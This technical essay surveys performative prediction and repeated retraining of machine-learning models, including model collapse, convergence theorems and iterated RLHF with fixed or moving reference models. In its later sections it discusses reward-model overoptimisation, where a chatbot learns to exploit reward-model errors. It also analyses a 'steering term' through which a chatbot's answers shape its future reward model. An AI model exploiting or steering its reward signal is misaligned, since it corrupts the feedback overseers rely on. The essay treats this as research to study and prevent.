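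Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that most such studies discarded the old data every round. They trained small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) on simple children's stories. When each model's output replaced the previous data, the error on held-out stories rose each round. When the output was added to the existing data, the error stayed level or fell. For linear regression, they proved that the error stays bounded if data accumulate, while earlier work had shown that it grows steadily if new data replace the old. Their image models still got slightly worse with accumulated data, and according to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), some researchers think accumulation only delays collapse. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) describes the outcome as depending on the quality of the first model,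 the share of real data and the growth of the training set.

### Imperfect fitting

The bell curve shrinks because each round uses a finite sample. Hardt's calculation assumes a perfect fit to unlimited data, so this collapse does not occur in it. If all the data come from the model (λ = 1), his rule leaves the model unchanged.

Errors from finite samples matter more when the share of fresh data is small. Under the bound from *The Reflexivity Threshold*, if each round misses the exact retrained model by up to e, the lasting error can reach 1.1e with 90% fresh data and 10e with 10%. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) compared the same two shares in experiments with diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. The model's distribution stayed stable at 90%, but at 10% it kept spreading out as errors accumulated.

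A penalty doesn't solve this problem. If the company's estimate of the average outcome is off by up to η each round, the lasting error in Hardt's model can reach η/(1 + δ − b) for positive b. The signal's size at the fixed point is α/(1 + δ − b), so the error can be as large as η/α of the signal whatever the penalty. With α = 0.1, estimates that are off by 0.05 could distort the signal by half its size. In principle, a weak signal is enough for retraining to settle, but the company needs enough data to detect it. Rodemann, Fischer and colleagues (2026) prove a related trade-off for finite samples: the more a model affects its data, the less it can learn from them.

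More data or smaller steps can reduce the noise. Hardt proves that a linear model updated on one data point at a time still converges to the same fixed point if the steps shrink at a suitable rate. For generative models, *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (Wang, Niu and Li, 2026) analyzes a training pool that keeps all old data and adds a fixed mixture of real and model-made samples each round. The paper assumes that the model's error would fall at least as fast as n⁻ᵖ if it trained on n independent samples. After t rounds, the error is then at most of order t⁻ᵖ or t⁻ᵃ, whichever falls more slowly, where a is the share of real samples in each round's mixture. (If p and a are equal, there is an extra logarithmic factor.) Experiments with simulated data, images and text showed the predicted convergence.

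Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Learning from Synthetic Data* when estimating a simple average from such a pool. If the real share of the new data is at least one half, the typical error falls like t^(−1/2), as it would with real data alone. If the share is smaller, the error falls like t to the power of minus that share, which is also Hardt's rate. In both analyses, finite samples don't by themselves prevent convergence in a growing pool, although convergence can be extremely slow when little of the new data is real.

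### Responses that are not affine

Assuming an affine response, where the outcome is a fixed signal plus a multiple of the prediction, is less restrictive than it looks. For yes-or-no outcomes and cross-entropy loss, only the log-odds have to be affine, so the probability itself can follow an S-shaped curve. The signal and the multiplier may also change over time. As long as the multiplier stays below some fixed number less than 1, the first model's effect on later models fades with retraining, even if the signal and multiplier never stop changing.

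But Farina and Perdomo point out that Hardt's result relies on one specific way of splitting the data into a part that depends on the model and a part that doesn't. In 2026, Ioannis Anagnostides and colleagues proved that without such a structure, finding a stable model under strong influence can be PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. Nobody knows an efficient general method for finding Nash equilibria.

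The affine assumption is doubtful even for Hardt's own example. He concludes that if a click is 90% display ranking and 10% quality, retraining eventually settles on quality. But a platform shows videos in an order, and the top video gets the same benefit from its position whether it leads by a little or a lot. Suppose that watch time is half the video's quality plus 8 minutes for whichever video is on top. If the worse of the two videos from the table is on top, it gets 10 minutes and the better one gets 5, so the retrained model keeps the worse one there. If the better one is on top, it gets 13 minutes and the worse one gets 2, so that order is stable too. Quality affects watch time in both cases, but retraining never corrects the first model's mistake. Neither a penalty nor normalization helps, because both scale the two predictions by the same factor and so leave their order unchanged.

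Amin and colleagues proved that a similar failure can occur in classification. In their example, a rare input is missing from the first dataset, and the model guesses its label wrongly. In later rounds, each new example of that input gets its label from the model with probability λ and gets the true label otherwise. The company keeps all the data and picks the classifier with the fewest errors, which in effect takes a majority vote on the rare input. If λ is above one half, the wrong labels can stay in the majority forever. The chance that they are always in the majority from the first new example onwards is 2λ − 1, which is 90% when the model supplies 95% of these labels.

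Hardt's language model would escape this trap because it reproduces proportions. If 5% of the labels are right, it gives the right answer 5% of the time, and its next training set contains slightly more right answers. A classifier that outputs only the majority label would never give the right answer. Chatbots fall between the two, because companies can lower the sampling temperature, which makes a model favour likely tokens more strongly. Rare answers then appear in the logs less often than the model's learned probabilities imply. In the experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, a lower temperature made quality fall faster when model output replaced the old data.

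### Data that no model has influenced

All of this requires part of the data to be the same whichever model the company deploys. The company doesn't have to know which part. Even a rating that depends mostly on what the current chatbot has led people to expect would meet this requirement, as long as it also depends a little on whether the answer is correct.

The answers that the new model learns to imitate have to come from outside the loop. In raw chat logs, the old model wrote those answers, so a company that fine-tunes on the logs without correcting anything has a fresh share of zero for this purpose, even though people wrote half of the conversation. The logs do contain outside material, such as a pasted contract or an error message, but it is mostly in the prompts, and Hardt's theory already allows for the model changing which prompts appear. A user's reply that the meeting is on Tuesday,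 not Monday, is also fresh information, but it counts only if the company uses it to correct the answer.

Ratings are a better source, since a person has to judge the answer. However, a model-independent signal can also be a bad one. The users who tried OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o liked it. If people enjoy flattery whichever chatbot they use, that enjoyment is part of the signal, and retraining on ratings would settle on it. Wang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for generative models: if the supposedly real data always come from the same biased source, the loop converges to the biased distribution. They also show that the early bias fades if the company keeps improving its source. (If the models change what people enjoy, the signal is no longer independent of them, which is a separate problem.)

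The best candidates are answers that something other than a chatbot can check. A program passes or fails its tests no matter who wrote it, and a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof. Forecasts are another possibility. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses forecasting questions based on news articles, and each question has exact conditions, a date and a source for settling the answer. The label comes from what happens, unless the forecast is influential enough to change the outcome. Companies can also pay experts to write or correct answers, as Google does with its reviewers, which works as long as the experts don't consult a chatbot.

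Knowing which text came from a model also helps. This is hard to tell on the web, as Wang and colleagues note, but a company knows which sentences in its own logs its chatbot wrote. Amin and colleagues show how valuable such knowledge can be with an algorithm that compares each new label with the deployed model's prediction. A label that differs from the prediction can't have come from the model, so it must be true. By learning from these differences, the algorithm reaches the right classifier at any fresh share above zero, including in the example where the majority vote fails.

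The overall share of fresh data can be misleading, because Hardt's calculation applies to each context separately. A training set that is 5% fresh on average might be 30% fresh for programming and have no fresh data on comforting a grieving friend. In programming, reducing an error to a tenth of its size would then take 7 rounds. In comforting a friend, λ is 1, so the model would keep its initial manner unless something it learned from other tasks carried over.

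## The case that the guarantee does not reach language models

Hardt treats each prediction as a number that the company can set separately. But a company trains a network whose billions of parameters affect all its predictions at once. Perdomo and colleagues state their conditions in terms of parameters, and a chatbot fails most of these conditions. Some are hard to state for a chatbot at all. So the guarantee doesn't apply, but that doesn't show that retraining will go wrong.

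### One model, many parameter vectors

The theorem requires a strongly convex loss, which has a single lowest point, but a neural network's loss normally has many. Each layer consists of hidden units, simple functions whose weighted outputs feed the next layer. Swapping two units along with their weights changes the parameter vector but leaves the model, and therefore its loss, the same. A layer of 1,000 units has 1,000! possible orderings, a number with 2,568 digits.

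A network with two hidden units that computes a₁·max(0, w₁x) + a₂·max(0, w₂x) can be trained to return its input x. It does this perfectly when a₁ and w₁ are 1 and a₂ and w₂ are −1. Swapping the units gives another perfect network. Halfway between the two, all four parameters are 0 and the output is 0 for every input, so the loss is higher there than at either perfect network. This loss isn't even convex, because a convex loss is never higher at the halfway point than at both ends.

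A penalty on large weights made the simulated bank's loss strongly convex, but the bank used a logistic regression, which has no hidden units. In a network, a penalty strong enough to do this would leave each layer able to do no more than a single unit. The loss would have only one minimum, and because swapping two units in a layer doesn't change the loss, all the units in that layer would have to be identical at the minimum. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, warn more generally that adding such penalties to force convergence can eliminate the meaningful stable points.

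The duplicates are fairly harmless, because swapping a network's units doesn't change its behavior. The lack of curvature is more serious, because it can prevent retraining from converging, as in the linear-loss example.

### Units for text and for parameters

Sensitivity (ε) compares how far the data move with how far the parameters move. A bank can measure changes in its applicants' debt in dollars, but differences between texts have no natural unit. If distance is the number of changed words, "take the tablets with food" is as close to "take the tablets without food" as it is to "take the tablets with water". Distances between embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts, reflect meaning better, but ε then depends on which embedding model is used.

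A simpler option is to set the distance to 0 for identical texts and 1 for all others. The earth mover's distance between two sets of logs is then the share of texts that would have to change, which makes ε easier to understand. But β limits how much the gradient changes per unit of distance, so β would have to be very large, at least as large as the biggest difference between the gradients of any two texts, however unusual.

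Parameters cause a worse problem. Suppose part of a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. The weights (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) both leave the input unchanged, but adding 0.01 to w₂ raises the output by 1% with the first pair and doubles it with the second. Because w₁ can be arbitrarily large, no finite ε covers every version of this model. Transformers, the networks behind most chatbots, have pairs of weight matrices in their attention layers that can be rescaled in the same way. Limiting the size of the weights could make ε finite, but the theorem also needs εβ/γ to be below 1, and here there is no positive γ.

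Users react to what a chatbot writes and never see its weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) argues that none of the big applications of performative prediction justify measuring sensitivity in terms of a model's parameters.

### Training that stops early

Theorem 3.5 assumes that each retraining finds the exact minimum of the loss. Fine-tuning doesn't, because it usually starts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of an earlier model, and stops after a limited number of steps. Fine-tuning is closer to repeated gradient descent, but the convergence proofs for that method also require strong convexity.

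In the one-line model, training that starts from the current model may cover only a share s of the distance to the best fit. This acts like a gradient step of size s, so it can stop oscillation but not runaway growth. At m = −1.2, covering 90% of the distance each round is just enough of a reduction for the loop to settle. Partial training also slows a loop that would have settled without it. At m = 0.5, covering 10% of the distance each round raises the number of rounds needed to cut the error tenfold from 4 to 45.

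The starting point of each training round also matters. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes three options for a chatbot trained repeatedly on ratings. The company can start each round from the latest model, from the original fine-tuned checkpoint, or from somewhere between the previous round's starting point and the model that round produced.

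In the one-line model, restarting each round from a fixed checkpoint changes the multiplier from m to sm, where s is the fraction of the distance to the best fit that each round covers. A loop with m = 1.2 then settles if s is less than five-sixths, but not at the performatively stable model. With a = 1, a checkpoint at 0 and s = ½, it ends at 1.25, whereas the stable model is at −5. Hardt's penalty also makes the loop settle by moving its endpoint.

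### Responses that jump

People make many yes-or-no choices about a chatbot, such as whether to click thumbs up or switch to a rival. If these choices cause abrupt changes in the data, they violate the sensitivity condition, as the doctor's cut-off does.

But jumps in individual behaviour don't have to produce a jump in the data. Suppose each user leaves once the chatbot's error rate exceeds a personal limit, and these limits are spread evenly between 0% and 20%. If the error rate rises from 5% to 5.1%, only 0.5% of users leave. If everyone had a limit of 5%, they would all leave at once. So the condition may fail mainly when many people share a limit, for instance because an employer chooses one chatbot for its whole staff.

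The company can also cause jumps. A chatbot that always writes the most probable token can switch from one word to another after a tiny change in their probabilities. Random sampling avoids this, because the frequencies in the logs then change smoothly with the probabilities. Launch decisions can cause jumps too, since a small difference in A/B test results can determine whether a candidate replaces the old model for everyone or for no one.

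### New architectures and changing users

The theorem describes how one parameter vector changes from round to round. If a company replaces its model with a larger one, the two vectors have different numbers of entries, so the distance between them is undefined. Even two networks of the same size can be far apart in parameters but behave similarly if their training started from different random weights.

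The guarantee requires that the same model always give rise to the same data. Users who remember earlier models violate this requirement, and so do events unrelated to any model. An election or a new school year changes what people ask, and adding a search tool or changing a chatbot's hidden instructions changes its answers even if its parameters stay the same. As in Hardt's model with a changing signal, these changes don't necessarily make the loop unstable, but retraining may follow a moving target instead of settling at one point.

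### Reward models

In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues check whether the conditions hold for a company that repeatedly retrains a reward model on ratings of its latest chatbot. They treat the reward model as θ. Deploying it means training a chatbot to score well on it, and D(θ) is the resulting distribution of prompts and answers. A performatively stable reward model would still be the best fit to ratings of the chatbot's answers after the chatbot had been trained against it. They note that such a reward model would not be overoptimised, meaning the chatbot would not have learned to exploit the reward model's errors.

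Skeptics argue that the theorem does not guarantee linear convergence for retrained language models, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the chatbot trained on it. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) explains that if several answers tie for the highest reward, an arbitrarily small change in the scores can determine which of them the optimal chatbot gives. Ties are especially common when the reward is pass or fail.

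A KL penalty, which discourages the chatbot from moving away from a reference model, smooths out these jumps by an amount that depends on its weight c. The chatbot with the highest penalized reward gives each answer a probability proportional to the reference model's probability times e^(reward/c). Raising an answer's reward by 0.001 therefore multiplies its odds by e^(0.001/c), which is about 1.01 when c is 0.1 and about 22,000 when c is 0.0001, Wolf and colleagues' default. At that default, the response is smooth in principle, but ε could be enormous. Stopping training before the chatbot reaches this optimum would weaken the response.

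The appendix gives a brief argument about one condition and doesn't rule out convergence. Strong convexity also fails because the reward models are neural networks with 70 or 160 million parameters.

### The difficulty of finding a stable model

If εβ/γ is above 1, retraining may not find a stable model. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding one is PPAD-complete in general, which means it is exactly as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. This hardness result applies to other methods as well as retraining.

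The proof builds a loop around an arbitrary fixed-point problem. Let T be a rule that maps every parameter vector in a bounded region to another vector in that region, without magnifying distances by more than some fixed factor. Let the loss be ½‖θ‖² − θ·z, and suppose that deploying θ makes every data point equal to

z = (1 − h)θ + hT(θ),

where h is a small positive number. The best fit to these data is z itself, so retraining moves the model a fraction h of the way from θ to T(θ). The stable models are exactly the points where T(θ) = θ. Finding such points is hard in general, and Nash equilibria are one example. Yet εβ/γ is at most slightly above 1, because each retraining barely changes the model.

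If h is small, a model can look almost stable even though T would move it a long way. The problem is therefore hard near the threshold only if the answer must be accurate. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that, for squared error and an affine response, it is already hard at a ratio of about 1.07 if the tolerance, in their measure of stability, is 0.001. They also proved that any method that learns about the loop only by deploying models and retraining can need a number of retrainings that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

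This is compatible with Hardt's method of calculating the stable point of an affine loop from three consecutive models, because the hardness proof confines each parameter to the range from 0 to 1. Without such limits, finding the stable model only requires solving linear equations. The limits make it necessary to also find out which parameters end up at 0, at 1 or in between, and d parameters allow 3ᵈ combinations.

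These worst-case results make it very unlikely that any efficient method can find a stable model for every loop with strong influence, though they don't show that chatbot users respond the way the worst case requires. A guarantee for chatbots therefore has to rely on some special feature of how they affect their data, as Hardt's does, or aim for something weaker than a single stable model, as Farina and Perdomo do with mixtures.

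### Measuring outputs instead of parameters

Mofakhami and colleagues avoid several of these problems by measuring changes in a model's predictions. They define the distance ‖f − g‖ between two models as the root-mean-square difference between their predictions on the original data, from before any deployment. Networks with swapped units then count as the same model, and networks with different architectures can be compared. The theorem has four conditions:

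- The loss is γ-strongly convex in the prediction. Squared error, ½(f(x) − y)², satisfies this with γ = 1 even if f is a neural network.
- The slope of the loss with respect to the prediction is at most M.
- The data respond smoothly to the predictions: χ²(D(g), D(f)) ≤ ε‖f − g‖². The χ² divergence adds up (new probability − old probability)²/(old probability) over all possible data points.
- Deployment doesn't make important inputs too rare. The mean squared difference between two models' predictions on the original data is at most C times the same difference on any deployed model's data.

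Suppose also that the set of available models is convex, which means that averaging two models' predictions always gives the predictions of an available model. Then each retraining multiplies the distance between two models by at most √(Cε)·M/γ. If this factor is below 1, retraining converges to a unique set of predictions.

Networks of a fixed size generally don't form a convex set, so a separate version of the theorem covers them, and it applies only to squared error. If some network can always come within κ of the best possible prediction, and 2√(Cε)·M/γ is below 1, retraining gets close to the ideal stable model, with a remaining distance at most proportional to κ.

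This approach requires a stricter condition on the data, because the χ² divergence is infinite if the new model leads to data that the old one never produced. A condition based on the earth mover's distance would be less strict, but Mofakhami and colleagues constructed a loop that satisfies the other conditions and still alternates between two models forever, however small ε is in that distance. Khorsandi and colleagues later removed C from the ratio by comparing predictions on the deployed model's own data. They also proved that some loops fail to converge when the new ratio exceeds 1, so no better general threshold exists for retraining on the latest data.

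To test their theorem, Mofakhami and colleagues adapted the bank simulation of Perdomo and colleagues, replacing the logistic regression with a neural network with six hidden units. The network predicted each applicant's risk, f(x), as a number between 0 and 1 − δ, and the bank rejected the applicant with probability f(x) + δ. Rejected applicants replaced their easily changed features with those of another applicant chosen at random. For neural networks, the theory guarantees that retraining approaches the stable model when δ is above about 0.67. Retraining converged when δ was 0.7 and 0.9, and networks with 8, 16 and 32 hidden units also converged.

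This shows that a network with a nonconvex loss can converge. But a large δ leaves the model little influence. At 0.7, every applicant has at least a 70% chance of rejection by the bank, whatever the model predicts. According to the paper, the theory predicts neither convergence nor divergence for the smaller values tested, 0.1 and 0.4.

### Tokens with tiny probabilities

A language model gives most possible next tokens a tiny probability. Suppose it gives a rare token probability p in some context, and the company's training keeps p between p_min and 1 − p_min. The cross-entropy loss is −log p if the token appears and −log(1 − p) if it doesn't. Its curvature is always at least 1, so γ is about 1, but its slope can be as steep as 1/p_min, so M is about 1/p_min. If the loss is written in terms of log-odds instead of p, the slope never exceeds 1, but the curvature can be as small as about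 p_min. The theorem's ratio M/γ is about 1/p_min either way.

Rare tokens also increase ε. Suppose, as in Hardt's language model, that a share λ of the training data comes from the current model and the rest from fixed text, in which the token's frequency is also between p_min and 1 − p_min. A change of Δ in p changes the token's frequency in the data by λΔ. The χ² divergence squares this change and divides the result by a frequency that may be as small as p_min, so ε is about λ²/p_min. With C = 1, the theorem's ratio is about λ/p_min^1.5. The table shows how small λ must be for the guarantee to hold.

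| p_min | Share of model-written data that the theorem allows |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Below 3.7% |
| 1 in 100 | Below 0.1% |
| 1 in a million | Below 1 in a billion |

Yet retraining in this loop multiplies the error by exactly λ each round, so the process converges for any share below 100%. The theorem's limit is much lower because it combines the steepest slope, the lowest curvature and the rarest token, which never occur together. Using squared error would raise the limit in the last row to about one in a thousand, but companies normally train language models with cross-entropy.

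A full vocabulary makes the conditions even harder to meet. When a token appears, the loss depends only on the probability the model gave that token, not on how it divided the rest among other tokens. The loss therefore has no curvature in directions that change only that division, so strong convexity could hold only on average over many observations.

Some sampling methods also drop unlikely tokens. Wolf and colleagues, for example, sample answers only from the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. If all the data came from such a sampler, χ² would be infinite whenever the next model kept a token that the old one dropped.

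Long answers can make C enormous, because the context for each token includes everything the model has already written. If a new model lowers the probability of each token in a passage by a factor of 1.05, a passage of 100 tokens becomes about 130 times rarer, and one of 1,000 tokens about 10²¹ times rarer. Hardt's theory requires only that no context disappear completely.

Comparing models by their outputs solves the problems of swapped units and changing architectures, but it does not yet give a usable guarantee for next-token prediction. It also still requires the data to depend smoothly on the current model alone, which rules out abrupt changes in the data and users who change over time.

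### No guarantee is not the same as failure

The rare-token loop settles even when it exceeds the theorem's limit by a factor of almost a billion. A violated condition is therefore weak evidence about what a particular loop will do. Proving that a chatbot's loop can't settle requires showing that no stable model exists, or that retraining moves nearby models away from every stable one. Neither Wolf and colleagues nor Anagnostides and colleagues show this for a deployed chatbot.

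The original theorem can still cover a system that contains a language model if the company retrains only a small part of the system. In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) froze a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and retrained only a router, which chose between a fast and a slow way of answering each question. The router was a logistic regression on five features of the question.

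In each round, the router chose a mode five times for every question, and a fixed scoring rule picked the best of the five answers. The mode that produced that answer became the question's training label. Deploying a different router changed the labels because it changed how often each mode was tried. A penalty on large weights made the router's loss strongly convex.

After the final retraining, when the router was close to the stable one, a small change in the deployed router changed the next one by at most about 7% as much. At that rate, three rounds would reduce an error more than a thousandfold. Gao and colleagues reported their results only at round 55, when their worst-case bound on the remaining error fell below 0.001. Their router therefore has a convergence guarantee, and its estimated convergence is much faster than the guaranteed rate. But retraining changed only the router's few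 weights, while the 1.5 billion parameters stayed fixed.

In principle, a company could estimate a similar rate for an entire chatbot without knowing γ, β or ε. It could give two slightly different versions to random halves of its users, retrain the same checkpoint separately on each half's data, and compare the difference between the retrained models' answers with the original difference. It would repeat the training to separate the effect from chance. If the difference shrank, that would suggest retraining reduces this kind of change near the current model, even though the loss isn't convex. Other kinds of change could still grow, so the company would have to test more than one.

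## Why training on ratings is a different loop

Theorem 3.5 is about a model fitted to data. When a company trains a chatbot on ratings, it fits only the reward model to data. It then trains the chatbot to score highly on the reward model, which is different from training it to match the data.

Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, A and B, and 60% of raters prefer A. A chatbot that imitated the preferred answers would give A 60% of the time. A reward model fitted to the comparisons in the usual way scores A higher than B by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Without a KL penalty, the highest-scoring chatbot always gives A. With a penalty of weight c and a reference model that gives both answers equally often, it gives A 60% of the time if c is 1 and 98% of the time if c is 0.1. Training on ratings can therefore turn a modest majority among raters into a nearly uniform set of chatbot answers,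 which people then rate in the next round.

Perdomo and colleagues noted that reinforcement learning can be treated as a case of performative prediction. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) proved that repeatedly optimizing a reward converges to a stable policy (a rule for choosing actions) if the objective includes a suitable penalty and the rewards and environment respond smoothly to the policy. Their penalty is the same in every round, but a KL penalty may vary because a company can change the reference model from one release to the next.

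### Fixed and moving references

Let h be the log-odds of answer A, meaning the logarithm of A's probability divided by B's. At h = 0 the chatbot gives both answers equally often. The KL penalty's factor of e^(reward/c) becomes an addition in log-odds, so the best chatbot has

h(next) = h(reference) + (A's lead in reward)/c.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that c is 1 and that, after people have used a chatbot with log-odds h, the refitted reward model gives A a lead of 0.2 + 0.5h. The 0.2 is the model-independent signal. The 0.5h could arise because people come to like the answer they see most, or because the reward model's errors favor whatever the chatbot already does.

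If the company always uses the original model (h = 0) as the reference, each round gives h(next) = 0.2 + 0.5h. If it uses the previous release, each round gives h(next) = h + (0.2 + 0.5h) = 0.2 + 1.5h.

| Reference | h in releases 0 to 4 | Share of answer A | Limit of h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.35, 0.375 | 50%, 55%, 57%, 59%, 59% | 0.4 (A 60% of the time) |
| Previous release | 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.95, 1.625 | 50%, 55%, 62%, 72%, 84% | None (A approaches 100%) |

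Both rows have the same people, reward model and penalty weight. They differ only in the reference, which determines whether the loop settles.

More generally, if the lead grows by k per unit of h, the loop multiplier is k/c with a fixed reference and 1 + k/c with a moving one. The first expression has the same form as the theorem's εβ/γ, with the response in the numerator and the curvature, which the KL penalty supplies, in the denominator. With a moving reference, the curvature still limits how far the chatbot can move in one round, but each round starts where the last one ended. For any positive k, a heavier penalty therefore slows the runaway without stopping it.

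With a moving reference, the loop settles only if k is negative (and above −2c), for instance because people tire of an answer they see too often. It then settles where the two answers have equal rewards. Even at k = 0 it doesn't settle. If the reward model never changes and always gives A a lead of 0.2, h grows by 0.2 every round, and A passes 99% after 23 rounds.

A reward model's scores have some practical limit, so real ratings can't stay linear indefinitely. If A's lead can't exceed R in either direction, a fixed reference keeps h within R/c of its starting value whatever users do, but a moving reference provides no such limit.

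### Between the two

In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) analyze a reference whose log-odds are a weighted average of the original model's and the latest model's, with weight α on the latest. The multiplier in the example then becomes α + k/c. With k = 0.5 and c = 1, the loop settles only if α is below one half. When it does settle, a larger α makes the chatbot give A more often, 69% of the time at α = 0.25 and 88% at α = 0.4.

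Their own model has any number of answers and fixed preferences between each pair. An answer's reward is its average chance of beating an answer drawn from a mixture, in which a share λ comes from the current chatbot and the rest from a fixed source. They prove that the loop converges to a single distribution of answers if

α + λs/(2c) < 1,

where s measures how far the preferences are from indifference. The company can meet this condition with a heavier penalty, more comparisons from outside the loop or a reference closer to the original model. At α = 1 the condition always fails unless λs is 0, when it is exactly at the limit.

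At α = 1, the outcome depends on people's preferences. If those preferences form a consistent ranking (in a slightly stronger sense than usual), the chatbot ends up giving only the top answer. With two answers, a 60% preference for A gives A a constant lead of 0.1, so h rises by 0.1/c each round until the chatbot almost never gives B. If the preferences instead form a symmetric cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the chatbot's answers circle around an even mixture and never settle.

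To see how common these outcomes might be, Chen and colleagues ran their equations on preference tables they built from human ratings of chatbot answers. In 4,924 tables with a consistent ranking, raising α or λ/c made the final chatbot less varied. In 118 tables without a consistent ranking, the same change made the swings larger. Loss of variety is therefore the more common danger in these data. The researchers compared each pair of answers on a randomly chosen quality, which can create a cycle even if no rater has cyclic preferences. They also iterated a formula instead of training a language model, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly variety would be lost in practice.

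### Why developers move the reference anyway

A fixed reference also limits improvement. If A is better for everyone, a chatbot that gives it only 60% of the time is worse than one that always gives it. According to *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025), developers almost always use the initial fine-tuned model as the reference, but several teams have reported better results from updating it.

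In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024), Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues updated the reference model during training on a fixed set of human preferences. When they trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, updating the reference improved win rates by 8.4% to 15%, depending on the training method. The answers were also better at the same distance from the original model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) periodically resets the reference to keep long runs of reasoning training stable.

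Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that if the reward model stays the same, i rounds with a moving reference have the same optimum as a single reference with penalty weight c/i. The formula above gives the same result, because i rounds add i times the lead divided by c. In their experiments, though, resetting the reference worked better than weakening the penalty on that schedule. They attribute this to the moving reference keeping the chatbot close to answers that proved good in the previous round, while a weaker penalty lets it move away from them.

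These results support moving the reference a limited number of times within one training run. They don't cover a company that moves it at every release for years and has people rate each new model. Gorbatovski and colleagues never collected new preferences, so their data couldn't change in response to the chatbot.

A company's actual reference may be hard to classify. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained 15 versions of the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each version starts again from Llama 3.1, which resembles a fixed reference, but the first stage fine-tunes it on high-scoring answers written by recent models from the same process. During reinforcement learning, the reference is a running average of the starting model and later checkpoints. Earlier versions can therefore influence the reference through the data,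 even though Meta discards their weights. In Chen and colleagues' terms, α is probably strictly between 0 and 1, but the published description isn't enough to calculate it.

### The term that ordinary training leaves out

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes a problem that arises with either kind of reference. The company treats the reward model as fixed while it trains the chatbot, but the chatbot's answers determine what people will rate, and so what the next reward model will learn.

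Let θ be the chatbot's parameters and ψ the reward model's. J(θ, ψ) is the chatbot's average score minus the KL penalty, and ψ*(θ) is the reward model that results from fitting it to ratings of θ's answers. A chatbot trained with foresight would maximize J(θ, ψ*(θ)). By the chain rule, the slope of this objective has two parts:

slope = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂ψ)(dψ*/dθ).

Ordinary training follows only the first part, which is how the score changes if the reward model stays the same. It ignores the second part, which Gauthier and colleagues call the steering term. This is the effect that the chatbot's answers have on its future scores by changing the reward model. Repeated retraining in performative prediction leaves out a similar effect. It takes the current data as given, so it can settle on a model that is performatively stable but not performatively optimal.

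They then express the steering term as an adjustment to the reward for each answer y to a prompt x:

effective reward = r(x, y) + g · I(x, y).

I(x, y) is the direction in which the reward model's parameters move if this answer gets slightly more weight in its training data. The vector g measures how much the chatbot's average score changes per unit change in each of those parameters. An answer therefore gets a bonus if training the reward model on it would raise the chatbot's average score.

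Training a chatbot to maximize its score after the reward model is refitted can be a safeguard if the ratings are honest, even though it seems to encourage the chatbot to corrupt the reward model. Suppose the company fits the reward model by squared error, including a freely adjustable constant added to every score. The average score on the chatbot's answers then equals their average true rating, so maximizing the score after refitting would maximize true ratings (apart from the KL penalty). The argument doesn't carry over exactly to comparisons between two answers, because those determine only differences between scores.

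Calculating the steering term exactly is too expensive for a large reward model. Gauthier and colleagues approximate it by asking how training on an answer would change that answer's own score. Under squared error, the correction amounts to

corrected score = r − s(r − U),

where U is the answer's true quality and s is larger if training on the answer would move its score more. Suppose one answer scores 8 but deserves 5, while another scores 7.5 and deserves it. Ordinary training prefers the first. With s = 0.2 for both, the first drops to 7.4 and the second wins.

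Nobody knows U in practice, so a second version of the correction estimates the error from the reward model's latest update. If the update lowered the model's confidence that one answer beats another, that confidence had probably been too high. In the chatbot experiment below, the estimated error had the right direction for about 93% of candidate answers.

### How a reward model can fail to learn from its mistakes

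The simplest example by Gauthier and colleagues shows why refitting may not repair an error. An answer is a list of numbers y, the reward model scores it w · y, and a penalty on large numbers replaces the KL penalty. The highest-scoring answer always points in the same direction as w. The company gets a true rating for that answer and updates w, but because the answer points along w, the update can only make w longer or shorter. The reward model never learns that another direction would be better, because the chatbot only produces answers that point along w.

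This loop provably converges under mild conditions, but the answer it settles at is not the best one, even among answers in the same direction. The general problem has been called alignment collapse, although in this case the loop is stable.

They also simulated a reward model with two layers of 32 units that trained on the last 50 rated answers. Corrected training reached the best answer, while ordinary training first moved towards it and then drifted away. Either widening the layers to 256 units or keeping every past rating largely fixed ordinary training. Keeping only the last 500 ratings did not reliably fix it.

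### The test on a chatbot

For a more realistic test, Gauthier and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter version of Llama for 500 steps. At each step, the chatbot wrote eight answers to one prompt and learned to imitate the highest-scoring one, with or without a correction. The reward model then learned from a comparison between that answer and one by a frozen copy of Llama, which also judged the comparison. Another language model compared the trained chatbots' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

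| First chatbot against second | First better | Second better | Tie | First's share of decided comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using true preferences, against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Correction without them, against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Correction using true preferences, against correction without them | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

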